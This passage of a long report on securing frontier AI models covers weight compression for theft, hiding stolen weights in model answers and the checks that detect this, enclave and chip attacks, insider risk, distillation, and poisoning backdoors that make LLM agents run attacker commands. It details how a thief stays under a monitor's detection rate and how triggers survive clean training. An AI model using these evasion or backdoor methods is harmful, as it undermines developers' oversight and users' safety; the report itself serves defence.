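### How far a thief could compress the weights

Developers often compress models to half or a quarter of their size to run them more cheaply. They seldom go much further, because the compressed model has to work well and run quickly as it stands. A thief can compress the model much more, then repair the damage with extra training after the theft. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this helps the thief.

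They compressed two small open models from the Chinese company Alibaba by replacing groups of weights with entries from a shared list of typical values. After the repair training, they tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, on which guessing scores about 25 percent.

| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction in size | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | None | 56.5 |
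| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | None | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5 |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points at 1.15 bits per weight. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, though going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. The repair training used about 0.01 percent as much text as the original training. The repair training can't have supplied the model's knowledge, because a model that started with random weights scored only 25.6 after the same training.

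The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at 11-fold compression. But it also received only a twentieth as much repair training, so the experiment doesn't show that larger models are harder to compress. Brown and colleagues suspect they are easier to compress. When they compressed Meta's Llama-3-70B to 0.1 bits per weight, a 160-fold reduction, the result closely matched the original weights. They did not run the restored model, so the claim that thieves could reach 100-fold compression is a conjecture.

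The 14-fold result may also overstate the danger to a leading developer. MMLU mostly tests knowledge, and a model could keep its score while losing the ability to carry out long research tasks. The reduction is also measured from 16 bits per weight. If a developer already stores its weights at 8 bits, compressing them to 1.15 bits shrinks the file only 7-fold. But a state could do far more repair training than was used to get this result.

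A developer could settle this for its own model by compressing it as far as possible, restoring it, and testing how well it still does demanding work such as long programming tasks. The developer could then base its output limit on the size of the smallest version still worth stealing.

### Changing the weights themselves

Brown and colleagues also tested three defences that alter the weights. One was extra training that makes the weights less similar to one another and so harder to compress, but it made compression only 3 to 10 percent more costly. This defence weakens gradually, but it adds very little delay even at first.

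Another defence changes the weights at regular intervals without changing the model's answers, so a thief who takes the file in pieces over several months gets pieces that don't fit together. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who proposed the idea in 2023, also described a way around it, which is to convert every version to a common form with a standard calculation. In an experiment, this let researchers recover one layer of a model easily, although recovering all the layers at once was much harder. The defence is brittle because a method that undoes one change will undo later ones too.

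The researchers preferred a forensic watermark, a faint pattern in the weights that records where and when a copy was made. Adding one to a layer took a tenth of a second, and they could still read it without error after some further training. They did not test it against someone trying to remove it. A watermark could strengthen a threat of punishment by helping a government identify the thief, but it doesn't stop the theft. An investigator would have to get hold of the stolen weights to read the watermark, which is unlikely if a state keeps them inside its intelligence agencies.

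### Why customers' answers set a floor

A developer that sells access to a model can't set the output limit below what its customers receive. Brown and colleagues assume a service with 100 million daily users, each receiving about 10 pages of text, or 30 kilobytes, a day. Together they receive 3 terabytes a day, about 35 megabytes a second. A limit of 10 kilobytes a second would serve fewer than 30,000 of them.

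A thief who controls the machines can hide stolen data in the model's answers, a practice called steganography. For example, the choice between two equally suitable words can stand for a 0 or a 1. The thief then collects the answers through ordinary-looking customer accounts.

The researchers modelled the theft of a 3.6-terabyte model's weights through answers sent to 200,000 accounts, with stolen weights making up a tenth of the data in each answer. On those assumptions, the theft takes about 16 years, or six months if the thief compresses the weights 32-fold. If the chance of detection is 0.1 percent each day, compression raises the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed from 0.2 percent to 83 percent.

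The type of output affects the time needed for the theft even more than compression does. If each user also receives one image a day, stealing the uncompressed weights takes about four months. Adding half an hour of speech a day reduces that to six days. These estimates are crude because they assume that more active thieves are no easier to notice, but they suggest that a developer should generate images and speech on separate machines from those that hold its best language model.

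Developers have other ways to reduce the minimum amount of data that must leave the protected area. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning before sending out its answer, or combining many results into one. The protected model could also send out only a plan for an experiment, for less capable models outside to carry out. These measures suit internal research better than a public service, whose customers still expect full answers.

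### Checking that answers are genuine

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible token and picks one using random numbers. The numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so a second machine with the same weights, prompt and seed should pick the same tokens. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a trusted machine repeat a random sample of a service's answers and flag any tokens it would not have picked.

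The two machines won't always choose the same token, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them. Rounding changes the choice only when two tokens are almost tied, which happened for about 2 percent of tokens in the experiments. A thief can therefore hide data only in these near-ties. If each near-tie offers two choices, it carries one bit, for an average of 0.02 bits per token, compared with almost 17 bits for a free choice among 100,000 tokens.

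For one open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the researchers calculated that the check would limit a thief to less than 0.5 percent of the information in the traffic, with a false-alarm rate below 1 percent. That would slow a theft at least 200-fold. In their example, stealing a 1-terabyte model from a service that sends out about 1 terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of one. But they assume the weights can't be compressed. If a thief could compress them 16-fold, 200 days would fall to less than two weeks.

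The check takes fairly little compute. A machine can process a finished answer in a single pass, which is usually several times faster than writing it, and it only needs to check a sample.

Deciding how many odd tokens should trigger an alarm is harder, and Rinberg and colleagues left that to each developer. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested the simplest rule, which is to raise an alarm at the first token in the most suspicious category. Against a thief who didn't know the seed, the rule missed every theft on all four models tested. It also raised a false alarm on every series of honest answers. The thief chose only likely tokens, which never fell into that category, while rounding differences in honest answers sometimes produced tokens that did.

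Their alternative adds up evidence over many answers. It starts with a score of 1, raises the score after an answer with a mismatch that rounding seldom explains, and lowers it or leaves it unchanged after any other answer. It raises an alarm if the score reaches 200. The chance that it ever raises a false alarm stays below 1 percent however long it runs, provided that the prompts and machines resemble those used to set it up.

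This method caught every thief who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. A thief who knew the seed could do better by altering only near-ties. On the model Qwen3-32B, the method caught such a thief at 0.026 bits per token, but on Qwen3-30B-A3B a thief sending 0.030 bits per token went undetected for all 250 answers in the test.

At 0.03 bits per token, a thief with the same 200,000 text accounts would need almost 70 years to steal a 2-terabyte model, even after compressing it 16-fold. Without the check, the thief would need about seven months. The two-week figure is much less reassuring, but it assumes that the thief can read everyone's answers, not just those sent to accounts they control. A real theft would also involve billions of answers, which would give the system far more evidence than 250 would, although it would still never detect a thief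 who kept exactly to the honest rate of mismatches.

Output checking gradually weakens as attackers get better at imitating rounding errors. It fails completely if they take over the checking machine or can predict which answers it will check. Rinberg and colleagues assume that neither happens and that the weights can leave only through the model's answers, and they warn that the method can't protect weights on its own. A good test would give a hostile team control of a model server and let it try to send out a known file, using prompts of its choice because some may produce many more near-ties.

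### Confidential computing

Limits and checks matter once an attacker can read the weights. Confidential computing is meant to keep attackers from reading them by processing data in an enclave, a hardware-protected area that even the machine's operator isn't supposed to be able to read. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among the measures they considered.

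An enclave relies on memory encryption and attestation. With memory encryption, the processor scrambles data before sending it to the memory chips, so someone who reads those chips learns nothing useful. Attestation lets a machine prove what software it is running, because the processor records that software and signs the record with a secret key. A developer can keep its weights encrypted and release the decryption key only to a machine whose signed record shows genuine hardware and approved software. A cloud company could then run the model without its staff being able to read the weights.

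AI chips make this harder. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish chips that have their own enclave from designs that extend the main processor's enclave to the AI chip. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that Nvidia's system controls which programs can read an AI chip's memory but doesn't encrypt the memory, because decrypting the weights each time the chip used them would be too slow. Someone who could physically probe the memory might therefore read the weights.

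Jain and colleagues propose scattering the weights around the chip's memory, so that a raw copy is hard to reassemble without the record of where each piece was stored. They describe their aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy", and an attacker who obtains that record can undo the scattering. They estimate that confidential computing slows a model's responses by 10 to 20 percent, and say that most models run without it.

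### The 2025 attacks on enclaves

In 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on enclaves, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. In each, the attacker fits a small device between the processor and its memory. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, all three exploit the fact that the processors always encrypt the same data in the same way, which lets an attacker recognise repeated values or reuse an encrypted value without knowing what it means.

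Battering RAM and WireTap worked only on an older type of memory, DDR4, SecurityWeek reports. TEE.fail, by researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix, worked on the newer DDR5 and therefore worked against the latest enclaves from Intel and AMD. The attacker needs physical access to the server, control of its operating system kernel and three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). The researchers spent less than $1,000 on equipment, CyberInsider reports.

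TEE.fail extracted secret attestation keys, in some cases from fully updated machines, according to The Hacker News (2025). An attacker with such a key can make an unprotected machine pass as a genuine enclave. TEE.fail showed that this also defeats the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips, which relies on the main processor's enclave. A developer that trusted attestation alone might then send its decryption key to the attacker.

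Intel and AMD published advisories, but neither plans to issue a fix, according to SC Media. The researchers broke a protection that the two companies had never promised, though developers may have hoped for it. Encryption that scrambles the same data differently each time would resist these attacks, but it would probably require new chips.

Enclaves also have software flaws. A timeline by the computer security blog Unmitigated Risk includes CacheWarp, a software-only attack on AMD's enclaves from 2023, and HyperTheft, which extracted model weights in 2024. Makers can often fix these flaws with an update, but a state may know of others that nobody has reported.

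### Why physical access matters most against states

TEE.fail requires an attacker to fit a device to a server's memory slot, which a remote hacker can't do. A state can get physical access by bribing a technician, altering a server on its way to the data centre, or ordering a company on its own territory to let its agents in. Confidential computing is supposed to let a developer run its model without trusting the cloud company's technicians, but those technicians have the physical access that the attack requires.

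Confidential computing is therefore unreliable against a state with someone in the building, since one stolen key can defeat the whole check. It still helps against remote attackers, who may be unable to read the weights even if they control the operating system. An attacker would struggle to get even three minutes with an open server in a building where nobody is ever alone with the machines. A developer needs both the guards and the enclave because they protect against different attackers. A developer that rents machines in many other companies' buildings has much less control over who gets near them.

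To test an enclave, a developer could load it with dummy weights and give independent researchers the access a dishonest technician would have, for a few minutes at first and later for several days. The developer would have to repeat the test for each new generation of chips, because a new design can introduce new flaws.

### A sealed module for the weights

A secure weight module would be a tamper-resistant box that holds the AI chips and the weights and lets out only the model's answers, providing the sealed hardware that RAND's SL5 benchmark calls for. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked the module, which still has to be designed and built, eighth in importance.

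A chip can't calculate with encrypted weights, so the box would have to protect more than the encryption keys. Thiergart and colleagues want tamper protection to cover the computing cores and memory too. If sensors detected someone opening the box, it could erase its contents. The developer would lose little if the weights were erased, because it would have encrypted copies elsewhere, but false alarms could repeatedly put expensive machines out of service. Sealed machines would also be harder to repair and cool.

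A thief might also get the weights out through software, without opening the box. Two programs that are harmless separately may reveal protected data when run together. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, addresses this by having the AI chip verify the order of its tasks without trusting the main processor. A developer could instead allow only a few large programs and verify that no combination of them could leak the weights. This might avoid the need for a new chip, but it would make the software more complex.

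An attacker who opened one module might get only part of a 2-terabyte model, since a model that size is normally spread over many chips. A design flaw would be worse, because the same method would work on every module. A laboratory could test the design by trying to read dummy weights from a batch of modules and recording how many months it took and how many modules erased themselves. Even a perfect module would send out answers, so the developer would also need output limits and checks.

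### Stray signals and small secrets

Side-channel attacks can exploit a chip's power use, the timing of its operations and its radio emissions. Each 10 decibels of metal shielding cuts the escaping radio power to a tenth, so an attacker has to get closer or listen for longer.

The size of the weights also helps, since a faint signal would take a very long time to carry terabytes. But an encryption key may be only 256 bits long. Even at 0.03 bits per token, the rate that went undetected in the test by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues, a thief could send out such a key in about 8,500 tokens, or 13 pages of text. A thief who had already copied the encrypted weights, perhaps from a backup or a disk in transit, could then decrypt them.

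Encryption replaces a large secret, the weights, with a small one, the key. Limits on outgoing data that would hold back the weights for decades can let the key out in an afternoon. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want each AI chip to store its keys in a separate component that the host computer can't read. Developers also still need to guard encrypted copies of the weights carefully, because an attacker who has one needs only the key to read it.

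A developer could measure how much its building leaks by running a model with a known key and known weights, then asking specialists outside the shielding to recover as much of both as they can. The developer could then tell from the number of bits recovered per day whether its keys or its weights are at risk.

### Tampered chips

Shielding, enclaves and sealed modules all assume that nobody altered the chips before delivery. *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates an alteration to a Wi-Fi device's radio circuits that adds one byte of an AI model's weights to each normal transmission. The change made the circuits' logic only about 1 percent larger. Under a good connection, a receiver within Wi-Fi range could collect the largest of the four models tested within two hours.

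The models were small and did tasks such as recognising images. The prototype had no AI chip, so the researchers supplied the weights directly to the radio circuits. At one byte per transmission and 1,000 transmissions a second, a 2-terabyte model would take 63 years to send. Data-centre machines also don't need radios. The method therefore poses little direct threat to the weights of a leading model, but an equally small change to a data-centre chip might leak its keys or switch off a protection.

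Inspection is an unreliable defence against altered chips, because one in the right place may be enough for the attack to succeed. Suppose a state alters 10 chips in a delivery of 100,000. If the developer inspects 1 percent of them at random, it has a 90 percent chance of examining none of the altered ones. Even if it does examine one, it still has to recognise a change that adds very little to the circuit.

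A developer can reduce the risk by buying from factories it trusts. The US government's Trusted Foundry programme exists for this purpose, but Thiergart and colleagues note that private companies can use it only when working for the government. A developer could also test its inspectors by secretly adding altered chips to some deliveries and counting how many the inspectors find.

### Air gaps and Stuxnet

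An air gap means that protected machines have no network connection to the outside world. The best-known attack to cross one is Stuxnet, malicious software that researchers discovered in 2010. It damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, whose control systems had no internet connection. The software could spread on removable drives, and once inside it changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially acknowledged it.

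Stuxnet proved that an air gap alone doesn't keep out a state's software. An isolated AI network would face the same danger, because it still needs software updates, training data and new equipment from outside. But the attackers at Natanz only had to get a small program in to do damage. Someone stealing model weights also has to get terabytes of data out, and a program on an isolated network has no connection through which to send them.

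The attacker could instead ask a person to carry the weights out. A 2-terabyte disk fits in a pocket and bypasses every limit on the network. Brown and colleagues exclude this possibility from their calculations by assuming that the attacker has nobody inside. An air gap protects weights well against remote attackers, but it can fail in a single day if an employee copies the weights onto a disk and leaves with it.

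In the best test, a team acting as attackers would try to bring a harmless program into the data centre with routine deliveries, and then try to get a file of dummy weights out by any means, including in someone's pocket. The NIST control that Thiergart and colleagues adapted for their standard already requires organisations to test whether data can be taken out. Their draft doesn't specify how often to test, so a developer could comply by testing once every few years.

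## People, research secrets and copying through the public interface

An employee who knows how a company trains its models can take that knowledge elsewhere without copying any files. A state can also learn from a model by querying it as a customer would. If these routes give a state most of what it wants, even perfect security for the weights would preserve little of the developer's lead.

### Why a short idea is hard to guard

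With a limit of 10 kilobytes a second, copying a 2-terabyte model would take years, but a page of text would get through in a third of a second. Checking the model's answers for hidden data wouldn't help much either, because a thief hiding 0.03 bits per token could fit that page into about 1,200 pages of ordinary answers.

Some of the most valuable ideas in AI are short enough to leak in a conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say an overheard phone call could have leaked the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to defend. Size gives some protection to other insights, such as a training system that takes tens of thousands of lines of code.

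The researchers cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a state that learned all its rival's techniques four months early would need about 30 percent less computing power for the same result. This rate is an average, and a single idea could be worth far more or far less. Secrecy is also temporary, because competitors can work out some ideas from a finished product or discover them independently.

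### What the RAND workshop found

In May 2025, RAND asked 20 experts how attackers might obtain such ideas. Ten attended a workshop in San Francisco and ten contributed separately. Six of the 44 attack vectors in the resulting study are specific to insights:

- former employees who pass on what they know
- elicitation, in which a spy draws out secrets through friendly conversation
- watching or listening from outside a building
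- hiding cameras or microphones inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoning training data so that a company's own model copies secrets to a less secure place

A hidden microphone may be enough to steal a research idea, though it is at most one step in a longer operation to steal model weights. The study describes how Australian agents posed as aid workers renovating government offices in East Timor in 2004 and bugged the cabinet room during oil negotiations. Spies could similarly bug any place where an AI company's researchers discuss their results, which might include a conference dinner.

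Participants considered human intelligence the most serious category of threat and rated human routes highly feasible for attackers at every level from OC1 to OC5. The routes that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list as open to everyone are tricking staff and learning from former employees, which succeed mainly because the company is careless. Recruiting a spy is harder for an amateur, and RAND's 2024 scores for weights gave bribery the lowest mark at OC1 and OC2.

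Three of the 20 participants were experts in human intelligence attacks, and only one was an expert in AI research. AI researchers, who would have to work under the resulting rules, therefore had little say. The study refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix covers a different subject, so the ratings are hard to check.

### How compartments work

The study's main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing research into separate areas and giving each person access only to what their work requires. The study illustrates this with a fictional researcher, Dr Chen, who chooses training data. Another team has found a much cheaper way to train models, and she needs to know how well it works with different kinds of data. The table shows what happens to her request at each of the five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5).

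| Level | How Dr Chen gets her answer | What an attacker in her account or team's systems can reach |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | She opens the other team's files and reads the whole recipe | Every team's research |
| ISL2 | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who shares a summary | Her own team's work and anything others have sent her |
| ISL3 | Someone cleared for the recipe writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and sends it through a monitored channel | Her team's work and the summary, while repeated requests to other teams set off an alarm |
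| ISL4 | Two authorised people approve the summary, and her copy carries a mark that would identify it if it leaked | Her compartment's files, but no encryption keys for any other |
| ISL5 | She doesn't know who works on the recipe. A security officer reviews the summary, and staff hand it over on a disk under a two-person rule | Her compartment's files, with no network connection to any other |

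Compartments protect a company's research as a whole much better than they protect any one idea. Suppose a company has five compartments, and a state has an independent 50 percent chance of getting into each. The state has about a 3 percent chance of getting into all five, but about a 97 percent chance of getting into at least one. If one short idea accounts for most of the value, compartments help mainly by reducing the number of people who know it.

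AI assistants can undo this separation. A coding assistant that can read every team's files may suggest one team's secret method to another. In 2025, researchers showed that a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat let an attacker extract code from private repositories. A company can restrict each assistant to one compartment, but this makes the assistant less useful.

### What the top levels would do to a research organisation

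At ISL4, a company would monitor its researchers' building entries, meetings and messages for unusual behaviour. Researchers would need approval for foreign travel, and those with the most sensitive access would have to disclose relationships that might expose them to pressure. They could work remotely only from approved offices. Guards would search people leaving secure areas, where Wi-Fi and personal phones would be banned. The company would plant slightly different false details in copies of its documents to help trace a leak to a person or team.

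At ISL5, nobody could work on protected insights remotely or discuss them outside secure areas, and some staff might have to live on site. People in the most sensitive compartments could not work in any other compartment. Research often advances when someone combines ideas from different fields, so this rule could slow the research it is meant to protect. Some measures would also need government help.

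Participants with traditional cybersecurity backgrounds questioned whether soundproofing and radio shielding were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence agencies considered them essential. Supporters of strict security and people worried about its cost generally agreed that security was needed and that strict measures would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether the benefit justified the cost.

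For most research, the strictest security rules probably aren't worth the delay. A company with a four-month lead that slowed its work by 20 percent for two years would lose 4.8 months, more than its lead. It could instead apply the strictest rules to a few exceptional ideas and keep the rest at ISL2 or ISL3, which RAND's framework allows. But it would have to recognise those ideas before they spread through the company.

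### Insiders and the cost of suspicion

States recruit insiders with money, appeals to their beliefs, romance or threats. A spy may ask an employee for a small favour that seems harmless, then reveal that it was a crime and threaten to report them unless they do more. A state can also train its own agent for years to become a strong job candidate. An insider may also take secrets for a private venture, as Linwei Ding apparently did.

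Two-person rules protect model weights well because a second person can see someone copying a file. They protect ideas much less well, because once two researchers have read a training recipe for legitimate reasons, either can repeat it at home.

Vetting has a similar gap. At ISL3, companies run commercial or government background checks on new staff in sensitive jobs, and at ISL5 they require government clearance or an equivalent. These checks can miss a carefully prepared agent, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely on compartments to limit what any one agent can learn. ISL4 also includes compulsory holidays, because a temporary replacement may notice something a spy has been hiding.

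The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* did not place vetting among their top ten priorities, though the agenda includes it. Their view differs from the RAND workshop's, perhaps because the two groups answered different questions. An expert can think that spies are the greatest threat and still doubt that vetting will catch them.

Most people who look suspicious will be innocent. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, two of whom are spies, and its checks catch 80 percent of spies but wrongly flag 2 percent of everyone else. On average the checks flag about 40 innocent people and fewer than two spies. The company should therefore investigate carefully before dismissing anyone who is flagged.

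The burden is likely to fall disproportionately on foreign-born staff. ISL5 limits the most sensitive insights to people cleared by a single country and rules out routine sharing with foreign nationals. As Thiergart noted, many technical staff at US AI companies are not US citizens, so the rule would exclude some of the people best able to do the work. The concern is real because a government can threaten relatives who live under its control. But that danger depends on where a person's family lives, so a naturalised citizen may face it too.

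Citizenship is also a poor guide to loyalty. Two of the spies cited in RAND's studies, Ana Montes and Robert Hanssen, were US officials with security clearances. If foreign-born employees expect suspicion, they may be less willing to report that a foreign agent has approached them, and the company would lose one of its best warnings. The company could avoid some of this harm by basing its rules on each person's access and helping anyone under threat.

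### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, doesn't require a spy. Limits on outgoing data can't prevent it, because the developer sends the answers to users intentionally.

In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that, according to the agencies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, "likely" with the Chinese government's knowledge. CyberScoop quotes the agencies' claim that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

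According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, the companies hid their activity by sending requests through resellers known as transfer stations. These resellers conceal where a request comes from and spread traffic over many paid accounts. The agencies also disputed DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million because it left out the cost of the distilled data. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that DeepSeek had said the figure covered only its final training run.

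Anthropic has published the most detailed numbers. In February it attributed more than 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In a June letter to two US senators, it accused Alibaba of generating more than 28.8 million between 22 April and 5 June, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*. In September it attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba from May to July, with a peak of nearly three million a day, The Straits Times reports. The June and September figures cover overlapping periods, so adding them could count some exchanges twice.

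Anthropic can see its own traffic, but outsiders can't check how it linked the accounts to Alibaba. It also has an interest in the outcome, because the June letter asked Congress for tighter limits on chip exports and penalties for distillation. The agencies' accusation makes the general claim more credible, though it is unclear how much of their evidence came from the companies that had complained.

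The accused have given few detailed answers. When the White House made a similar accusation in April, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. The Reuters report on the 151 million exchanges included no reply from the companies. In a separate dispute, Alibaba is suing over its listing by the Pentagon as a Chinese military company. Just Security points out that distillation is a common and often legitimate technique. The complaint is about fake accounts and deliberate evasion of the developers' defences.

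### What developers can do about it

According to ExecutiveGov (2026), the agencies want developers to look for suspicious accounts, give those accounts less useful answers and share their findings with other companies. Warning signs include an account that runs nonstop and a new subscription that quickly reaches its usage limit.

Some methods are harder to spot. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their own customers' live conversations to Claude and trained on its replies. Real customers' questions would look much more like normal use than questions written for training.

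When a developer suspects an account of copying its model, it can quietly switch the account to a weaker model, shorten the reasoning in answers, vary their style or add random noise, so that the answers make worse training data. If it suspects the wrong account, an honest customer could get worse service and might never learn why. The agencies advise telling safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, since they could otherwise test a weaker model without knowing it.

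Sharing information is more promising, because a campaign that looks small to each developer may look large when they combine their records. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked information and incident sharing second in importance. Anthropic already shares some intelligence with authorities and other companies, according to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

These defences weaken gradually. A blocked company can buy new accounts, but doing so takes time and money, and the company loses access to the model in the meantime. So far this doesn't seem to be enough to deter copying. Anthropic reported far more traffic in September than in February, though some of the increase may come from better detection.

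Threats have not visibly worked either. The White House's April memo, written by science adviser Michael Kratsios according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), publicly accused the copiers. It also previewed steps to hold them accountable, according to CNAS (2026). Lawfare doubted that the plan would frighten Chinese laboratories, and Anthropic says Alibaba kept copying after the memo.

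### What a copy lacks

Distillation trains a model to imitate another model's answers to the kinds of questions the copier asked. The copier still needs a capable model of its own and the chips to train it. The copier also learns little about abilities that the developer blocks, and nothing directly from a model that no customer can use. Someone who steals the weights gets all of these abilities.

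| What a state obtains | What it gains | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The whole model at once, without the developer's restrictions | Chips to run it |
| Algorithmic insights | Better models in future | Chips, data, engineers and time |
| Distilled answers | Some of the model's abilities | A capable model of its own, chips to train it and access to accounts |
| An open model | A somewhat less capable model that nobody else can monitor | Chips to run it |

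Even an incomplete copy can be useful to a state. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reports that Chinese organisations use distilled models, or have proposed using them, for surveillance and for military and cyber operations.

A developer could distill its own model to measure how much capability it is losing to copiers. It could train a weaker model on as many answers as a suspected copier had collected, then compare this copy with the original on long, difficult tasks. If the copy did well on short tests but failed at months-long research projects, the developer would know that the original's most valuable abilities were still hard to copy through the public interface.

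### How much lead a perfect vault would preserve

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. This is consistent with Bengio and colleagues' estimate of less than a year. The gap may be smaller for some tasks. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July and claimed that it matched leading Western models such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Critics immediately accused Moonshot of distillation.

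A developer's lead lasts only until a rival catches up by the quickest available route. Suppose a state could steal a model's weights two months after release, or download an equally good open model after four. Preventing the theft would extend the developer's lead from two months to four. If the developer also slowed distillation enough to delay the open model to nine months, preventing the theft would extend the lead to nine. Protecting weights is therefore worth more when developers also close the other routes.

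A four-month lead can still matter. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues calculate that larger training runs and better algorithms together have increased effective computing power more than tenfold a year. At that rate, it more than doubles in four months. Estimates of the open-weight lag also usually start from a closed model's public release. If a developer uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, and open models take another four months to catch up, a vault could protect a lead of up to ten months. Stolen research ideas might reduce that lead, but the thief would still have to train a model with them.

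A thief also wants more than overall capability. Anthropic says it disrupted a suspected Russian espionage group that was using Claude against Ukrainian government and military targets. If the group had been running a stolen copy on its own machines, Anthropic could not have seen the activity or cut off access. An open model offers the same privacy, but it may lack the particular ability a state needs. The case for guarding model weights is strongest for abilities that developers keep from the public, such as advanced hacking skills, because neither distillation nor an open model reliably provides them.

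## Whether models can be protected from sabotage and manipulation

A state that can't steal a rival's model may still want to change what the model does. It might want a military system to overlook a tank, or an AI assistant to run a harmful command on an official's computer. Manipulation is harder to notice than disabling a data centre, because a manipulated model can work normally until a critical moment. The attacker also doesn't have to move terabytes of data out of a building, so limits on outgoing data don't help.

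Data poisoning, or tampering with the training data, can make a model worse in general or add a backdoor while leaving its ordinary performance intact, as *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) explains. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a certain phrase. An employee who can alter the training could also plant a backdoor.

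The third way is to mislead a trained model with a crafted input. A printed pattern on a vehicle might stop a camera system from recognising it. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that a language model will read. A jailbreak is also a crafted input, but the attacker is the user.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

Developers train language models largely on text from public websites, and anyone can put up a website. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1 percent, which would be impractical for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

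The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Larger models got more text, up to about 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. They wanted the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise.

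At every model size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. They made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest models' training text but only 0.00016 percent of the largest models', so the attack's success depended on the number of documents rather than their share of the text. The researchers found the same pattern with a backdoor that switched a model from English to German. It also held when they fine-tuned finished chat models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, even when they increased the clean data a hundredfold.

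An attacker wouldn't need a government's resources to write 250 web pages, but the experiment doesn't show that this many could sabotage a leading model. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and users would notice it quickly. After pretraining, the first stage of training, developers also train a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests (post-training). Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoor would survive post-training. When they kept training a model on clean text alone, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened.

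### Backdoors in models that can act

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor, meant to make an AI agent run a command of the attacker's choice. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them poisoned. This time the experiment also included post-training, which used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a user's computer.

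The backdoor survived the clean training. The researchers gave the largest model each request 32 times. When the requests contained an everyday piece of text as the trigger, the model produced the harmful command at least once for 92.7 percent of them. A success rate as low as 8 percent per attempt could produce that result. With a rarer trigger hidden in other material, the model produced the command at least once for 10.5 percent of requests. Larger models were more vulnerable. On the smallest model, the everyday trigger worked for only 13.1 percent of requests.

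Ordinary testing would have missed the backdoor, because without the trigger the models almost never produced the command and did as well as clean models on tests of general ability.

This attack used far more poison than the earlier one, about 500,000 documents at a share of 0.1 percent. When Hu and colleagues cut that to 2,500 and used the rarer trigger, the largest model produced the command for only 1.4 percent of requests, a result from a single training run. The figure of 250 documents is therefore a poor guide to how many it would take to control an agent. A state could still write hundreds of thousands of documents with AI and spread them over many websites, but they would also have to get past the developer's filters. Nobody has shown whether the number needed for this kind of backdoor stays constant as models grow.

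### Looking for a backdoor in a finished model

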